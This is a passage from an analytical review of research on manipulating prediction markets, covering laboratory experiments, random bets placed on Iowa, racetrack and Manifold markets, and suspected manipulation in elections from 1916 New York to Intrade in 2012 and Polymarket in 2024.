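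In *Price manipulation in an experimental asset market* (Veiga and Vorsatz, 2009), 12 people traded an asset whose value was either high or low, and only three of them knew which. Some of the markets also included a robot that tried to manipulate the price. When the value was low, the last price of the round was significantly higher with the robot than without it. The robot lost money on average, although it sometimes made a profit.

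A larger experiment with 432 students, reported in *Aggregation and Dissemination of Information in Experimental Asset Markets* (Veiga and Vorsatz, 2008), gave a weaker result. The students traded an asset worth 125, 375 or 525 units. In some sessions, four of the 12 students knew its exact value. In others, six or all 12 had partial clues. The students knew that an uninformed robot was trading, but not what rule it followed.

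The robot never changed the last price significantly. It raised the average price over the round in only one of nine comparisons, from 234 to 303, when the asset was worth 125 and four students knew this. If the robot had no real effect, nine independent comparisons would still have about a 37% chance of producing at least one result below the usual 5% threshold, and this result was barely below it (p = 0.046, one-sided). Chance is a less likely explanation than that suggests, because the first robot had succeeded in the same situation, with a low value and fully informed insiders.

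Veiga and Vorsatz attribute the difference between the two experiments to the number of insiders and the supply of shares. Traders could sell only shares they owned, so insiders who ran out couldn't push the price down any further, even if they were certain it was too high. A rough calculation supports this explanation. In the first experiment, the three insiders started with two shares each, so they had six to sell while the robot was buying ten. In the second, four insiders started with four shares each, for a total of 16.

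The second robot also made money, earning between 1,391 and 1,502 units a round depending on how the clues were distributed, while a student who never traded would have averaged 1,367. Where four students knew the asset's value, the uninformed students' earnings fell from 1,274 to 1,238 when the robot was present, and the informed students' earnings rose from 1,552 to 1,618. The advantage of being informed therefore grew from 278 units to 380. On these averages, manipulation made information more valuable, as Hanson and Oprea predict, but at the expense of the uninformed students rather than the robot.

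### Fake sellers in a finance class

Buckley, O'Brien and McGrath (2013) ran a market more like a company's internal one in *An Investigation of the Effect of Malicious Manipulations on Prediction Market Performance*. For ten weeks, 67 final-year finance students forecast the Friday price of assets such as crude oil and the Dow Jones index. They traded with virtual money from Monday morning to Wednesday afternoon, and part of their course mark depended on their results.

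Each week, four fake traders spent all their virtual money selling in half the markets, which cut the forecast price by 6%. The students didn't know about the manipulation. The sample contained 36 manipulated markets and 36 undisturbed ones. The team later reported that the manipulation affected accuracy, but that other traders quickly reduced the damage.

Correcting the price was probably easier here than in most prediction markets, because a student could look up that day's oil price and see that a forecast 6% lower was doubtful. Comparing the market with a public estimate may also help outside the classroom, since Rasooly and Rozzi found live markets harder to manipulate when an external source offered probability estimates.

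### When suspicion is enough

A decision-maker can also lose by ignoring an accurate price. *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* reports an experiment with 14 sessions, each with eight traders and four managers. Each of three possible states of the world had its own security, which paid 10 units if that state was true. Half the traders learned that one of the two false states could be ruled out, and the other half learned that the other could.

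The managers saw the transaction prices and then voted. Choosing the policy that suited the true state earned each of them 400 units, choosing either of the other two lost them 400, and keeping the status quo earned them 100. A manager who cared only about her average earnings should therefore have voted for a policy if she was at least 62.5% sure it was the right one.

In some rounds, two of the traders knew that one state was false, but each earned 1,000 units if the managers chose the policy designed for it. The obvious tactic for these manipulators was to buy that state's security, although they knew it was worthless. Suppose Y is the true state and the manipulators buy X, knowing that it is false. The two honest traders who share their clue aren't fooled, but the other four traders know only that Z is false. When those four see strong demand for both X and Y, they can't tell whether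 the people buying X are informed or lying.

In half the sessions, everyone knew whether manipulators were active. In the other half, the managers and honest traders knew only that there was a 50% chance that manipulators were active.

| Manipulators active? | Did everyone know? | Highest price marked the true state | Votes for the right policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 92.9% | 87.5% |
| No | No | 95.2% | 71.4% |
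| Yes | Yes | 75% | 53.1% |
| Yes | No | 68% | 46.9% |

The first two rows show that prices identified the true state just as often when people suspected manipulation, but fewer managers voted for the right policy. If managers had always followed the highest price, they would have earned 374 units on average. Their actual votes were worth 237, or 37% less.

The evidence for this is fairly good, but each version had only seven sessions. Votes for the status quo rose from 2.4% to 13.1%, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.045). The right policy also won fewer rounds, though this result was slightly less certain (p = 0.065).

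The managers' caution was also more reasonable than the 374 figure suggests, because they didn't know that the market had no manipulators in those rounds. A fairer test combines all the rounds in which they faced this uncertainty, with and without manipulators. Following the highest price in those rounds would still have earned 242 units on average, well above the 100 from the status quo, so their caution did cost them money.

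The managers did worse still when manipulators were active. Prices had become less reliable, but following them would still have earned at least 130 units on average in both versions. The managers' votes earned less than the 100 units they would have got by ignoring the market and always choosing the status quo. Many managers voted against the market. When everyone knew that manipulators were present, 30% of votes went to a policy other than the one the highest price supported. Risk aversion can't explain that, because cautious managers could have chosen the status quo.

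Some mistrust was reasonable, since in five of the 14 sessions keeping the status quo would have earned more than following manipulated prices. But the managers could have used the size of the price differences as a guide. In rounds with manipulators where the highest price was at least four times the next highest, it corresponded to the true state in 25 of 28 cases.

Deck and colleagues saw something similar in forecasters who had already taken part in markets without manipulators. Once these forecasters knew that manipulators might be present, they moved their forecasts slightly against price changes, and they gained nothing from it. *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* also cites evidence of mistrust from experiments by Maciejovsky and Budescu (2020) in which some participants had a reason to manipulate. Markets used the available information better than group discussions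 did, but participants and outside observers trusted the discussions more.

### Why some manipulators failed

Whether traders knew the direction of the bias probably explains much of the difference between the experiments. In Hanson, Oprea and Porter's experiment, the students knew that a bonus would make people push the price up, so they could discount high bids. The traders in Deck and colleagues' experiment knew that a manipulator might be present, but he wanted the price to rise when the share was worthless and to fall when it was valuable. They couldn't correct for that without already knowing what the share was worth.

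Knowing that manipulators are present helps less than knowing what they want. In the mistrust experiment, the highest price was correct in 75% of markets with an announcement that manipulators were active, compared with 68% without one. This small improvement still left accuracy far below the 93% in markets that everyone knew to be honest.

Traders can correct a price only if they have enough money. In Kyle's model, informed traders respond to extra noise by placing larger orders. Deck and colleagues' traders had little room to do so, because they had 300 units each and faced a manipulator with 1,200. The manipulator also knew the outcome and had no reason to care about losses. Because the experiment combined all three advantages, its results can't show which one made the manipulation succeed, or how much money it required.

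*The number of manipulators* has a less obvious effect. Half of Hanson, Oprea and Porter's traders had a reason to manipulate and did no detectable harm, while Deck and colleagues' manipulators worked one at a time and ruined the price as a forecast. A lone manipulator gets the whole benefit of his efforts, whereas each member of a group is tempted to let the others bear the cost. This can't be the whole explanation, because the two manipulators in the mistrust experiment faced the same temptation and still did serious damage.

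The trading rule affects how much information the price contains before anyone manipulates it. A market with one security often fails to combine traders' clues, as happened in Hanson, Oprea and Porter's experiment. The mistrust experiment used a security for each state, and its prices were usually right without manipulation, so manipulators could reduce their accuracy more.

Jian and Sami (2012), in *Aggregation and Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, ran laboratory markets with market scoring rules and found that the markets combined information more accurately when people traded in a fixed order than when anyone could trade at any time. They also looked for bluffing, in which a trader misleads others about her information to profit later. Theory predicted more bluffing when traders' clues were complementary, meaning worth more together than separately. Jian and Sami found no support for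 this, although traders in the fixed-order markets did delay more, as theory also predicted. Nobody in the experiment appears to have had an outside reward for distorting the price, so the results provide little evidence about manipulators who are willing to lose money.

Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019), in *Information Aggregation Under Ambiguity*, studied traders who have imprecise beliefs and dislike that kind of uncertainty. In theory and in their experiment, the opening price set by an uninformed market maker could influence how much information the market eventually combined. Whoever sets that price may therefore be able to manipulate the forecast without placing a bet.

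### What student markets leave out

Rounds lasted two minutes in the mistrust experiment, three in Deck and colleagues' and five in Veiga and Vorsatz's larger one. A false price that lasts a whole round might also last only a few minutes in a market that stays open for months. No new traders can join the laboratory markets either, so if a manipulator outspends eight students, nobody with more money can arrive to bet against him, as someone might in a large public market. Both features probably make manipulation look more effective than it would be in a large public market.

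Other features of these experiments make correction look easier. Students know how many people have clues and how reliable those clues are. If a clue is right two times in three, a trader can calculate what it is worth. Someone betting on a war or a product launch has to guess who else has information, how reliable it is and whether it all comes from the same source. She may also not know there is a manipulator, whereas laboratory instructions often mention the possibility.

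The stakes are also small. Deck and colleagues' participants earned about $33 a day on average, which may be enough for students to take the task seriously but is little evidence of how a government or a rich campaign donor would behave. Their traders also couldn't respond to a suspicious price by paying for a poll or calling someone who might know the answer.

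## Random bets placed in live markets

To see what happens outside the laboratory, a few economists have placed bets in real markets and recorded what other people did next.

Experimenters choose the direction of these bets at random because real manipulators time their bets around news. A donor might buy his candidate's contract to hide the effect of a bad poll, or because he expects a good one. When an experimenter buys or sells at random, good news is as likely to follow a sale as a purchase. Over enough bets the news averages out, and any remaining difference between prices after purchases and prices after sales must come from the bets. Random bets also contain no information, so their effect on the price would disappear completely in a market that reflected only the facts.

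### Betting on a horse and taking it back

In *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, Camerer (1998) made bets of $500 and $1,000 at racetracks and then cancelled them. He compared each horse he bet on with another that had similar odds before the bet.

At a racetrack, all the bets on a race go into a pool. The track takes a cut, and the people who backed the winner share the rest. Suppose a pool contains $10,000, of which $1,000 is on one horse. Before the track's cut, that horse pays $10 for each dollar bet. If someone bets another $1,000 on it, its share of the pool rises to 18% and the payout falls to $5.50. If the bettor then cancels and nobody else has reacted, the payout returns to $10.

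Camerer's bets visibly moved the odds and tended slightly to draw other people's money to the horse he had backed, but the net effect was close to zero and not statistically significant. According to Rasooly and Rozzi, he cancelled the bets after around 12 minutes, and the effect disappeared within about 20 minutes.

Much of the effect vanished because Camerer took his money back, rather than because the market quickly corrected itself. His experiment tests whether bettors copy a large bet, as some manipulations require them to. In *Asset market manipulation*, Camerer recalls the story that Nathan Rothschild's agents sold shares during the Battle of Waterloo to drive the price down, so that others acting for him could buy cheaply.

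To explain the result, Camerer (1996) concluded in the working paper that bettors had not mistaken his bets for information. In the published article, he instead suggested that some had and others hadn't, and that their reactions roughly cancelled out. This is plausible because a large wager makes a horse look like a better bet to people who think the bettor knows something and a worse one to everyone else.

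Racetrack bettors also have good reason to ignore an early bet. The payout isn't fixed until betting closes, so someone with inside information does better to wait until the last moment, when nobody has time to copy him and reduce his winnings. In a prediction market, a trader fixes her price when she buys, so an insider has no such reason to wait.

### Eleven evenings on the Iowa markets

Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, left their bets in place. During the 2000 presidential campaign, one of the two researchers traded on the Iowa Electronic Markets, which had about a thousand active investors and let each person invest up to $500.

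Iowa ran two markets on the election. One paid a dollar if a candidate won the most votes nationally, and the other paid according to the candidate's share of the vote. Both depended on the national vote, so news that changed one price should have changed the other.

Rhode and Strumpf planned 11 rounds of trading, roughly ten days apart, and used a digit from the previous day's Dow Jones index to decide which party to back. In four rounds they bet in both the winner market and the vote-share market, making 15 bets in all. They spent $3,116, about 2% of the total trading volume. A typical bet was $240 in the winner market, or 28% of an average day's trading there, and $120 in the vote-share market, or nearly twice an average day's trading.

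They traded late in the evening, when few people were watching and it was hard to check whether a price change reflected a new event. This should have made the price changes they caused last longer.

When the researchers bet in only one market, the other served as a comparison. If traders took the bet for news about the election, both prices should have moved. If traders recognised it as uninformative, the price the bet had moved should have risen and then fallen back while the other stayed still. If nobody was paying attention, the price the bet had moved should have stayed at its new level.

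The results mostly fit the second possibility. On average, the bets moved the price by 4% of its value in the first half hour. Other traders undid half of this within two hours and all of it within twelve. The price in the untouched market did not change significantly.

Bets placed in both markets at once had a longer-lasting effect, moving prices by about 2% for about a day. Rhode and Strumpf think traders found these bets more convincing because a real insider would want to profit in both markets. Betting in both also left traders without an undisturbed price for comparison. But this result comes from only four rounds of trading and has wide margins of error.

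Bets later in the campaign had larger and longer-lasting effects, although the market had grown by then. They moved prices by about 8%, and half of that change remained after five hours but none after a day. Rhode and Strumpf suggest that people who joined late may have been less experienced and easier to fool.

### Small pushes in 817 markets

Rasooly and Rozzi had far more markets to work with. Between December 2023 and April 2024 they bet on Manifold, where users trade in a currency called mana. A dollar bought 100 mana. Users could not turn mana back into dollars, but they could donate their winnings to charity at the same rate.

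Manifold's users seem to have cared about being able to donate their mana to charity. When Manifold announced that it would cut mana's charitable value by a factor of ten, it gave users a short time to donate at the old rate. The number of donations to the most popular charity rose more than a hundredfold in a week. Many users also cared about their rankings. Automated programs that look for mispriced contracts did a large share of the trading.

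Each market had an equal chance of receiving a yes bet that raised the price by 5 percentage points, a no bet that lowered it by 5 points, or no bet. The questions covered subjects such as artificial intelligence, elections, wars and sport. Rasooly and Rozzi left out markets that had fewer than ten traders, were less than a week old or were due to close within 30 days. They also avoided closely related questions, so that a bet in one market would be unlikely to affect another in the sample.

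The bets opened a gap of 10 points between the yes and no groups, and more than half of it was still there two months later:

| Time since the bets | Gap between groups | 95% confidence interval | Share undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 6.6 to 8.4 | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 5.1 to 8.6 | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 2.9 to 8.2 | 44% |

Most of the correction in the first month came in the first week. Prices may have continued to revert after that, but the intervals are too wide to tell by how much. The 60-day figure also includes 46 markets that had already settled, whose prices would be near 0 or 100% whatever anyone had bet. Excluding those markets, the gap is 5.9 points.

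Rasooly and Rozzi had expected much more correction. They had planned a sample large enough to detect a gap of only 3 points after a week.

Busier markets corrected more of the push. So did markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, a forecasting site that publishes its own probability estimates:

| | Undone after a week | Undone in other markets | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
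| More traders than the median | 33% | 17% | 0.056 |
| Question also on Metaculus | 47% | 23% | 0.096 |
| More trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% | 0.041 |
| More trading since the market opened | 31% | 19% | 0.191 |
| More comments | 31% | 16% | 0.071 |

All five differences are in the direction Rasooly and Rozzi predicted, but only one is significant at the 5% level. The five are also not independent, since a market with many traders tends to have more trading and more comments. Rasooly and Rozzi couldn't assign these characteristics at random, so something else about popular questions may explain the faster correction. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders (56 on average), other people undid only 37% of the push in a week.

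One objection is that people might correct prices more carefully when they can keep the money. Rasooly and Rozzi were able to test this in late 2024, when Manifold introduced markets in Sweepcash, a currency that users could exchange for dollars at roughly one to one. They bet in 110 of these markets, spending $15.72 on average. A draft of their first study was already circulating, and they worried that repeated 5-point jumps would make traders suspicious, so they moved prices by 4 points instead.

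The initial gap of 8 points fell to 5.9 after one day and 4.6 after six. That is a reversion of 42%, compared with 25% after a week in the mana markets, but the margin of error is large enough that the true rates could be the same. The Sweepcash markets also tended to be busier, and among markets with some trading in the previous 24 hours, the mana markets corrected slightly more (51%, against 43%). The experiment therefore gives no clear evidence that real money speeds up correction, but it does show that a push can last several days in a real-money market.

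### Why traders leave part of a push in place

Rasooly and Rozzi's model explains how a push can survive even if every trader is paying attention. Each trader has her own estimate of the probability. She dislikes risk, so she bets on her estimate but doesn't stake everything on it. Suppose a manipulator buys yes shares and raises the price from 50 to 55 cents. The other traders respond as follows:

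- Those who think the chance is 55% or more reduce their holdings of yes shares, which now cost more.
- Those who put it between 50% and 55% sell their yes shares and buy no shares.
- Those who put it at 50% or less buy more no shares, which are now cheaper.

These trades lower the price, but not all the way back to 50 cents, because the manipulator still holds his "yes" shares. To cancel their effect on the automated market maker, the other traders would together have to hold an equal number of extra "no" shares. They don't want any extra at 50 cents, because they were already content with their holdings at that price. They will hold more only if "no" shares stay cheaper than before, so the price of "yes" settles somewhere between 50 and 55 cents.

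To find out where the price would settle after the push, Rasooly and Rozzi simulated a market with 11 traders. Each had 100 units of money, and their probability estimates were evenly spaced from 0 to 100%. The market maker held 1,000 shares of each kind. After the push, randomly chosen traders adjusted their holdings one at a time. The price settled at about 53 cents on average over 10,000 runs, so the traders undid only about 40% of the push.

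The figure depends heavily on how much money the traders have. Under the market maker's formula, this push costs the manipulator about 106 units, more than any other trader owns. With 61 traders instead of 11, the simulated market undid 82% of the push. The 11 traders also undid more of the push when they agreed with each other, reversing 52% when they all thought the probability was 50%.

So far the traders have ignored the price when forming their beliefs. Rasooly and Rozzi then let them learn from it, using the formula

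belief = λ × price + (1 − λ) × prior

where the prior is the trader's own estimate and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much weight she gives the price. Subtracting this belief from the price gives

price − belief = (1 − λ) × (price − prior)

which is how wrong she thinks the price is. Suppose her prior is 30% and the price is 55 cents. If λ is 0, she thinks the price is 25 points too high. If λ is 0.5, she revises her estimate to 42.5% and thinks the price is only 12.5 points too high, so she bets less against it. If λ is 1, she believes whatever the price implies and has no reason to bet at all.

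The more traders learn from the price, therefore, the less of a manipulation they undo. In the simulation, they undid 33% of the push when λ was 0.4, 16% when it was 0.8 and nothing when it was 1. Traders only need to treat the price as a summary of what other people know for this to happen. They don't have to mistake the manipulator for an insider, or even notice his trade.

It is harder to tell how much traders in Manifold's markets learned from the price. A push can last without such learning, since traders in the first simulation gave the price no weight and still left 60% of the push in place. But Manifold's markets, which had 27 traders on average, undid only 44% of the push in 60 days, while simulated markets without learning undid 57% with 21 traders and 67% with 31. Learning may explain the difference, but so may inattention, because simulated traders keep returning to the market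 while real ones forget about it. The traders' wealth in the simulation was also assumed, not estimated from Manifold.

The Metaculus comparison is the most direct evidence of learning, because someone who can look up another forecast needs to rely less on the market's price. But only about 76 of the markets had a matching question on Metaculus, and those questions may also have attracted more attention.

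### Minutes, hours or months

Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that their pushes lasted because they were small enough to leave the price looking plausible. A much larger push might make the price look absurd, and traders might correct it immediately. This is reasonable, but they didn't vary the size of the pushes within either experiment, and it doesn't explain why the Iowa pushes faded sooner. Half an hour after Rhode and Strumpf's bets, the price in the winner market had moved by only 2.5 cents on average, about half as far as on Manifold.

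The number of traders per market is a better explanation. Iowa had about a thousand active investors for two markets on one election. Manifold had around 10,000 active users, but they had well over 2,000 markets to choose from. The average market in the experiment traded only about 25 mana in the day before the bet, so many of the random bets probably went unnoticed for some time.

Manifold's traders also had little to gain from correcting the price. Rasooly and Rozzi never spent more than 200 mana, or $2, on a market in the main experiment. If a 200-mana bet moved an accurate price from 50% to 55%, a trader who moved it back to 50% could expect to gain about 10 mana, or 10 cents if donated to charity. In the Sweepcash markets, reversing an average-sized bet would have been worth about 60 cents on the same assumptions.

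Outside estimates probably also helped in Iowa, where traders could compare the two markets with each other and with opinion polls. Racetrack bettors have seen many similar races and may broadly agree on what the odds should be. Many of Manifold's questions had no comparable source of estimates.

*Time to resolution* may matter because traders who correct a price sometimes have to wait for their profit. Bets on a horse race are settled the same day, and the Iowa contracts had at most 110 days to run. Some of Manifold's markets had well over a year left, so a trader might have to tie up her money for that long to gain a few per cent. None of the three studies varied time to resolution on its own, so we can only guess how much it matters.

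Some of the disagreement may also come from sample size. With only 11 rounds, Rhode and Strumpf could measure what happened over a few hours, before much news arrived, but not over a month. On Manifold, the standard error of the gap after 30 days was 0.9 points with 556 yes and no bets. With 11 bets in equally volatile markets, it would have been about 6.5 points, almost as large as the gap itself. The next round of bets in Iowa also arrived in the same markets about ten days later, which made longer effects harder to measure. The evidence that Iowa prices fell back within a day is still fairly good, because Rhode and Strumpf saw the average effect return to zero.

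### Did the forecasts get worse?

Rasooly and Rozzi found that their bets still affected prices 60 days later, but they did not measure whether this made the prices less accurate. Because the bets were random, some must have moved prices towards the truth.

The expected damage from a random push is easy to calculate. Let p be the price without the push, o the outcome (0 or 1) and d the size of the push. The Brier score with the push is

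(p + d − o)² = (p − o)² + 2d(p − o) + d²

If the push d is as likely to be positive as negative, whatever the price and outcome, the middle term averages zero, so the push worsens the average Brier score by d². This is 0.05², or 0.0025, at first, and would have been 0.0014 after a week, when about 3.7 points of each push remained.

The average loss of accuracy from these random bets would be very hard to detect. If the markets' usual Brier score was about 0.17, an experimenter would need around 1,900 markets for the average loss to be two standard errors from zero, even if she knew what every price would have been without the bets. A manipulator who always pushes prices in the same direction could do more damage, especially if prices already err in that direction, or less if they err in the other.

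The experiments also provide little evidence about Hanson and Oprea's theory, which concerns manipulation that traders expect. Manifold's users had no warning of the bets and no reason to do more research in advance.

Rasooly and Rozzi think their results somewhat understate the danger. They made one bet per market, while a real manipulator could bet repeatedly and vary the amounts to avoid suspicion.

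But the experiment was also limited to markets that were cheap to move. The $2 limit excluded many questions priced near 0 or 100%, where a 5-point change costs more, and any market with a large enough stock of shares behind its price. The results therefore apply best to small public markets, and it is unclear what would happen where the same push cost thousands of dollars.

Rasooly and Rozzi expect such a push to last longer, because traders with limited money would struggle to undo it and might assume that anyone spending so much knows something. Their data give some reason to doubt this. In the quarter of mana markets with the most trading, people undid 46% of the push in a week, nearly twice the average. Expensive markets also offer larger rewards for correcting a mistake. Rasooly and Rozzi did not test their prediction. Doing so would have cost far more than the $1,729 they spent on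 all 110 Sweepcash markets.

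## Attempts to move political betting markets, from Wall Street to Polymarket

Nobody has run an experiment that places million-dollar bets at random, so the evidence about large bets comes from real elections in which people suspected manipulation. Researchers studying these elections have to work out whether anyone was trying to mislead.

### Accusations on Wall Street

Between 1880 and 1944, New Yorkers bet openly on elections for president, governor and mayor. The betting peaked in 1916 at $158 million in 2000 dollars, more than twice what the campaigns spent that year. Newspapers printed the odds almost daily in the last weeks of a campaign, and readers had no scientific polls to compare them with until the mid-1930s.

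Politicians had a reason to influence the odds. Tammany Hall, the Democratic organisation in New York City, and Wall Street Republicans each reputedly kept a fund for betting. In 1916 Democrats claimed that money was reaching Wall Street to lengthen the odds against Woodrow Wilson, so that farmers upstate would be afraid to vote for a likely loser.

To identify attacks, Rhode and Strumpf searched newspapers for accusations of manipulation and found 46. In 19, someone had allegedly bet to push the odds away from what the facts justified. The other 27 concerned wash bets, which two confederates make with each other for publicity, and bluffs, which are offers the bettor withdraws when somebody accepts.

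They then estimated how far the Democrat's price was from its usual level in the same race on the days around each accusation. For the 19 alleged attacks, the differences in points were:

| Days after the alleged attack | Attack for the Republican, presidential races | Attack for the Democrat, presidential races | Attack for the Democrat, all races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.1 | +5.9 | +1.0 |
| 1 | −0.9 | +10.5 | +4.4 |
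| 2 | −0.8 | +4.2 | +5.4 |
| 3 | +1.4 | +6.5 | +6.1 |
| 5 | −1.9 | +2.2 | +4.6 |

Rhode and Strumpf conclude that prices returned close to their earlier level within days. That fairly describes the presidential races, but when they add state and city races, the Democrat's price is still well above its usual level on the fifth day. They acknowledge that manipulation seems to have lasted longer in local races.

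Half of the alleged attacks came within four days of the election, so a price that took five days to recover would still have been distorted when people voted. Its later recovery could not undo any effect on their votes.

Newspaper accusations of manipulation are weak evidence of what bettors were doing. People probably complained most when the odds had just moved sharply against their candidate, which real news can also cause. Prices also tend to fall back somewhat after an unusual jump, even if nobody has manipulated them.

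The effect of the fake bets is hard to separate from the effect of news. Rhode and Strumpf say that wash bets and bluffs had little or no meaningful effect. But they estimate that in presidential races, the Democrat's price was still about 5 points low five days after accusations of fake Republican bets. There were at most five such accusations, and the price had already been falling for several days, so the Democrats may have been losing ground anyway.

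The odds were useful despite partisan betting. The favourite for president almost always won, and about four-fifths of quotes, excluding even-money bets, favoured the candidate who won the popular vote. Rhode and Strumpf (2004), in *Historical presidential betting markets*, likewise judged the presidential market fairly efficient despite attempts to manipulate it. Narrow favourites won less often than narrow underdogs. This could have happened if parties were paying to make a candidate who was slightly behind look like the front-runner, but the difference is not statistically significant.

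### Forty-four points in three minutes

On 15 October 2004, the price of a contract on George W. Bush's re-election fell from 54 to 10 within about three minutes on TradeSports, a Dublin exchange that handled more than $15 million of bets on that election. The contract paid $10 if Bush won, and TradeSports quoted its price on a scale from 0 to 100.

TradeSports confirmed that a single investor's large trades had caused the fall. The blogger Donald Luskin accused the seller of trying to swing the election to John Kerry. He and others also suspected earlier trades, including those on 13 September, when the price dropped 13 points in 14 minutes.

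Rhode and Strumpf obtained a record of every trade over six weeks, without the traders' names. The two price falls were about ten times as large as any other change over such short periods, and trading volume was about a hundred times normal. Rhode and Strumpf left out two other alleged attacks because they happened during presidential debates, when real news was arriving.

Both prices recovered within an hour. The October price was no longer significantly below its earlier level five minutes after the selling began, while the September price took about 45 minutes to recover after the selling ended. The October push was bigger but faded faster, which fits Rasooly and Rozzi's suggestion that traders quickly correct a price that looks absurd, although two cases are not much evidence for it.

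The October attack was cheap. About 4,400 contracts sold for $21,000. If Bush's true chance was 54%, they were worth about $23,800, so the seller's expected loss was only about $2,800. Rhode and Strumpf point out that the attack received wide press coverage, and that a full-page advertisement in the Wall Street Journal would have cost $200,000. They think the attack may have succeeded if its aim was publicity. But the press was reporting on a suspicious trade, so it is doubtful that the coverage made Kerry look stronger.

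### The five per cent threshold in Berlin

A party normally needs 5% of the vote to win seats in a German state parliament. Supporters of a small party may vote for a larger one if they expect their own to miss the threshold, so a market price above 5% could help the small party.

Before the Berlin state election of October 1999, supporters of the Free Democrats, a small liberal party, are usually said to have bought the party's shares in a prediction market to make it look as if it would reach the threshold for winning seats. Later accounts disagree about which market they affected and by how much, so any single estimate of the effect may be unreliable.

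*Manipulation in political stock markets* (Hansen, Schmidt and Strobel, 2004) reports evidence of manipulation from two markets on that election. It also uses a model of behaviour to derive the conditions under which manipulation makes such markets a poorer substitute for opinion polls. In the abstract of the talk *On Manipulation in Information Aggregation Markets*, Strobel promises an example of "how and why such manipulations work".

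The Free Democrats won 2.19% of the vote and no seats, according to Surf Wiki's *1999 Berlin state election*. If the shares paid in proportion to the party's vote, someone who bought at 5 would have lost more than half their money. The case is still a useful counterexample to the Wall Street and TradeSports evidence, because an electoral threshold gives many people the same reason to push a price in the same direction.

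### The trader who kept backing Romney

Rothschild and Wolfers had spent years studying prediction markets and recommending them to others. A month before the 2008 presidential election, they raised concerns about manipulation in *Market Manipulation Muddies Election Outlook* (2008).

Much better data became available after the 2012 election. *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Rothschild and Sethi, 2015) examined nearly 300,000 transactions on Intrade, the Irish exchange where people bet more than $230 million on that election. The data included account numbers but not names, so Rothschild and Sethi could follow each anonymous trader's bets for two years.

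One trader repeatedly bet on Mitt Romney, either by buying Romney contracts or by selling Barack Obama ones. In the last two weeks before the election, the trader supplied about a third of all the money bet on Romney. The trader held almost all of these positions until the election and lost $6.88 million, by far the largest loss in the market.

His effect on the price was clearest on Election Day. That afternoon, the exchange's order book showed offers to buy more than 40,000 Romney contracts at 28 to 30 and offers to sell more than 35,000 Obama contracts at 70 to 71. As long as such offers remain, anyone can sell Romney contracts at those prices, so the price doesn't fall. Obama's price stayed near 70 there for several hours while rising on Betfair, a British exchange.

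Rothschild and Sethi traced most of these offers to the Romney backer. He spent more than $375,000 to hold the price in the 90 minutes before he stopped at 9 p.m. Obama's price on Intrade then quickly rose to the Betfair level. About an hour later the trader returned, supporting a much lower Romney price, and the gap between the exchanges reopened. This is good evidence that his trades were holding Obama's price down, because Betfair shows roughly what would have happened without them.

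Informed traders did not have enough money on Intrade to stop him. Buying all the Obama contracts on offer near 70 would have cost over $100,000, and nobody could transfer new funds at short notice.

A smaller gap had lasted much longer, with Obama's price 5 to 10 points lower on Intrade than on Betfair for the last few months of the campaign. If it was 70 on Intrade and 77 on Betfair, a trader could buy Obama for 70 cents on Intrade, bet against him for 23 cents on Betfair, and collect a dollar whoever won. She would earn 7.5% on her 93 cents. But she would have to deposit the full stake on both exchanges, convert dollars into pounds and perhaps pay Betfair a commission of 2 to 5% of her winnings.

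Those obstacles probably explain why the gap lasted, though not what caused it. The Romney backer may have contributed, but other traders also held strong views. Hanson and Oprea's theory predicts that traders will take advantage of a manipulator's mistakes. Some traders did, and the most successful account made $867,000, mostly by betting on Obama, but they did not bet enough to close the gap.

### The same bets for different reasons

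Rothschild and Sethi considered several reasons why someone might keep buying Romney contracts. They could rule out an attempt to profit from price differences between exchanges, because a trader doing that would have bought the contracts on Betfair, where they were cheaper.

Hedging, like the airline's bet on a war, was harder to rule out. In 2004, share prices had risen when Bush's chances improved, so someone betting against the stock market in 2012 might have bought Romney contracts as insurance against a Republican victory. But stock futures fell slightly when Obama's price dropped from 71 to about 65 after his poor first debate, and they rose slightly on election night as his victory became clear. Romney contracts would therefore have been poor insurance against a rise in the whole stock market, though they might have protected a narrower set of investments.

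He may also have believed that Romney would win. Romney contracts were cheaper on Betfair, but it was difficult for Americans to use. He never switched candidates, but neither did 87% of the Intrade accounts that traded Obama or Romney contracts. Rothschild and Sethi think wishful thinking is a plausible reason that so many traders stuck to one side.

The evidence that he was manipulating the market is mainly how he traded and when he stopped. He made large standing offers while news was arriving quickly, which was risky because better-informed traders could accept them before he could react. He withdrew just as the polls closed in Colorado, the last swing state still voting, when there was little reason left to keep Romney's supporters hopeful.

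But someone who sincerely thought Romney had an even chance might have traded the same way. He would have been happy to buy as many contracts as possible at 30, and a standing offer would have let him do so without pushing up the price he paid. He might also have stopped at 9 p.m. because the early results looked bad. Rothschild and Sethi call the trading an attempt at manipulation in their abstract, but they concede in the paper itself that the trader may have been betting on what he believed.

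Loyalty is another possible reason. Rhode and Strumpf note that politicians in old New York had to bet publicly on their own party's candidate, whatever they thought of him. In 1900 the Tammany leader Richard Croker made well-publicised bets on William Jennings Bryan, whom he did not favour. Such bets can raise a candidate's price even if the bettor only wants to keep his standing in the party.

In October 2024, a few accounts on Polymarket, a cryptocurrency prediction market, bet about $30 million that Donald Trump would win the US presidential election. His implied chance of winning rose above 60%, while polls and statistical forecasts suggested a nearly even race. Many commentators suspected that someone was trying to make Trump look like the favourite.

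Polymarket investigated and concluded that the accounts belonged to a French trader who was betting on his own view of the election. He later told the Wall Street Journal that he had commissioned polls asking people how they expected their neighbours to vote, because he thought ordinary polls missed some of Trump's support. Trump won, and the trader reportedly made more than $80 million. If he was telling the truth, he was trading on information rather than trying to manipulate the market.

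The episode shows that a bet's size and its effect on the price are not evidence of manipulation, because an informed trader with a lot of money also makes large bets, buys only one side and moves the price away from other forecasts. Traders who bet against the Polymarket price because they assumed it was manipulated lost their stakes.

Winning doesn't prove that a bettor was well informed, either. Suppose a large bettor is equally likely to be a manipulator, who would win half the time in an even race, or an informed trader, who would win two-thirds of the time. If he wins, the chance that he was informed rises only from 50% to 57%. His polls are better evidence than his winnings, because a manipulator would have had little reason to pay for them.

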